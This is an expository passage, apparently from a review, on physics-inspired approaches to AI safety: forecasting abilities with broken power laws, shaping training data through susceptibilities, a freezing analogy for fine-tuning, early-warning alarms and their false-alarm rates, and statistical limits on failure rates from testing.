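*Complex Systems View of Large-Scale AI systems* (Rish, 2023) recommends predicting abilities with *smoothly broken power laws*, which join several power laws with gradual bends. These curves can describe sudden jumps under certain conditions, and outsiders can apply them to a company's private models because fitting them requires only the models' scores. But each bend adds three constants, and scores from well before a bend contain little information about where it will occur. The fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues has been tested more directly, on models trained with up to about four times as much computation.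 Neither method uses a physical theory to derive the size at which a dangerous ability will appear.

Singular learning theorists propose a way to choose training data in *Patterning* (2026). It builds on *susceptibilities*, which measure how parts of a network respond to patterns in the data. The term comes from physics, where a magnet's susceptibility is the change in its magnetisation per unit of applied field. Developers would measure how different training examples affect the complexity of a wanted and an unwanted solution, then give more weight to examples that make the unwanted one more complex. In the earlier example, where Bayesian learning preferred the simpler solution up to about 9,100 examples, halving the difference in coefficients would lower that threshold to about 4,200. The paper's experiments shaped networks through their data, but they do not establish whether the method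 works on the largest models or makes them safer.

*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) compares training a chatbot to freezing a liquid. The original language model is like the liquid because its answers vary widely. Fine-tuning on example answers is like the formation of the first crystals, and later training, such as reinforcement learning, makes the model concentrate on answers it already favours. The paper predicts that fine-tuning will set firm limits on what the later stages can change. Developers could act on this prediction by correcting bad behaviour early, and an experiment could refute it.

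But a simpler argument leads to much the same prediction. Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers a model gives, and an answer with a probability of one in a million has only about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 attempts. To show that the comparison with freezing adds something, researchers would need a prediction that this argument does not give, such as how sharply behaviour changes during fine-tuning.

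Rish suggests watching for large oscillations in the loss early in training, which can be a sign that grokking will follow. Researchers can use the local learning coefficient to divide training into stages, but so far only after training has ended. For safety, the rate of false alarms matters as much as the amount of warning. If one training run in 100 involves a dangerous change, and an alarm catches every such change but also goes off in 10% of harmless runs, only about one alarm in 11 is real, and developers might start to ignore them. Howe's alarm for copying from context was tested for false alarms, but copying is not dangerous in itself.

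Limits on a model's behaviour outside the tests are the hardest to provide. If a model passes all of 10,000 randomly chosen tests, its failure rate is below about three in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At ten million requests a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 failures a day. Even this limit is not guaranteed to hold when real requests differ from the tests. Learning mechanics would not provide such limits, because it deals with typical behaviour, while a safety engineer may care most about one rare failure.

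*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) argues, as an outlook for AI safety, that an intelligent system cannot remain stable or beneficial unless it satisfies certain physical conditions, including bounds on irreversible flows of information. Even if these conditions are necessary for stability, they may not be enough for safety, because a stable system can still pursue harmful goals.

*The limited upside of interpretability* doubts that detailed knowledge of a model's internals would give reliable limits. It argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent in a particular environment is usually to run it there. Simplified models might still make robust predictions in new situations, but only about a few broad features. The naming game is an example. It correctly predicted that groups of models have a tipping point, but not where that point is.
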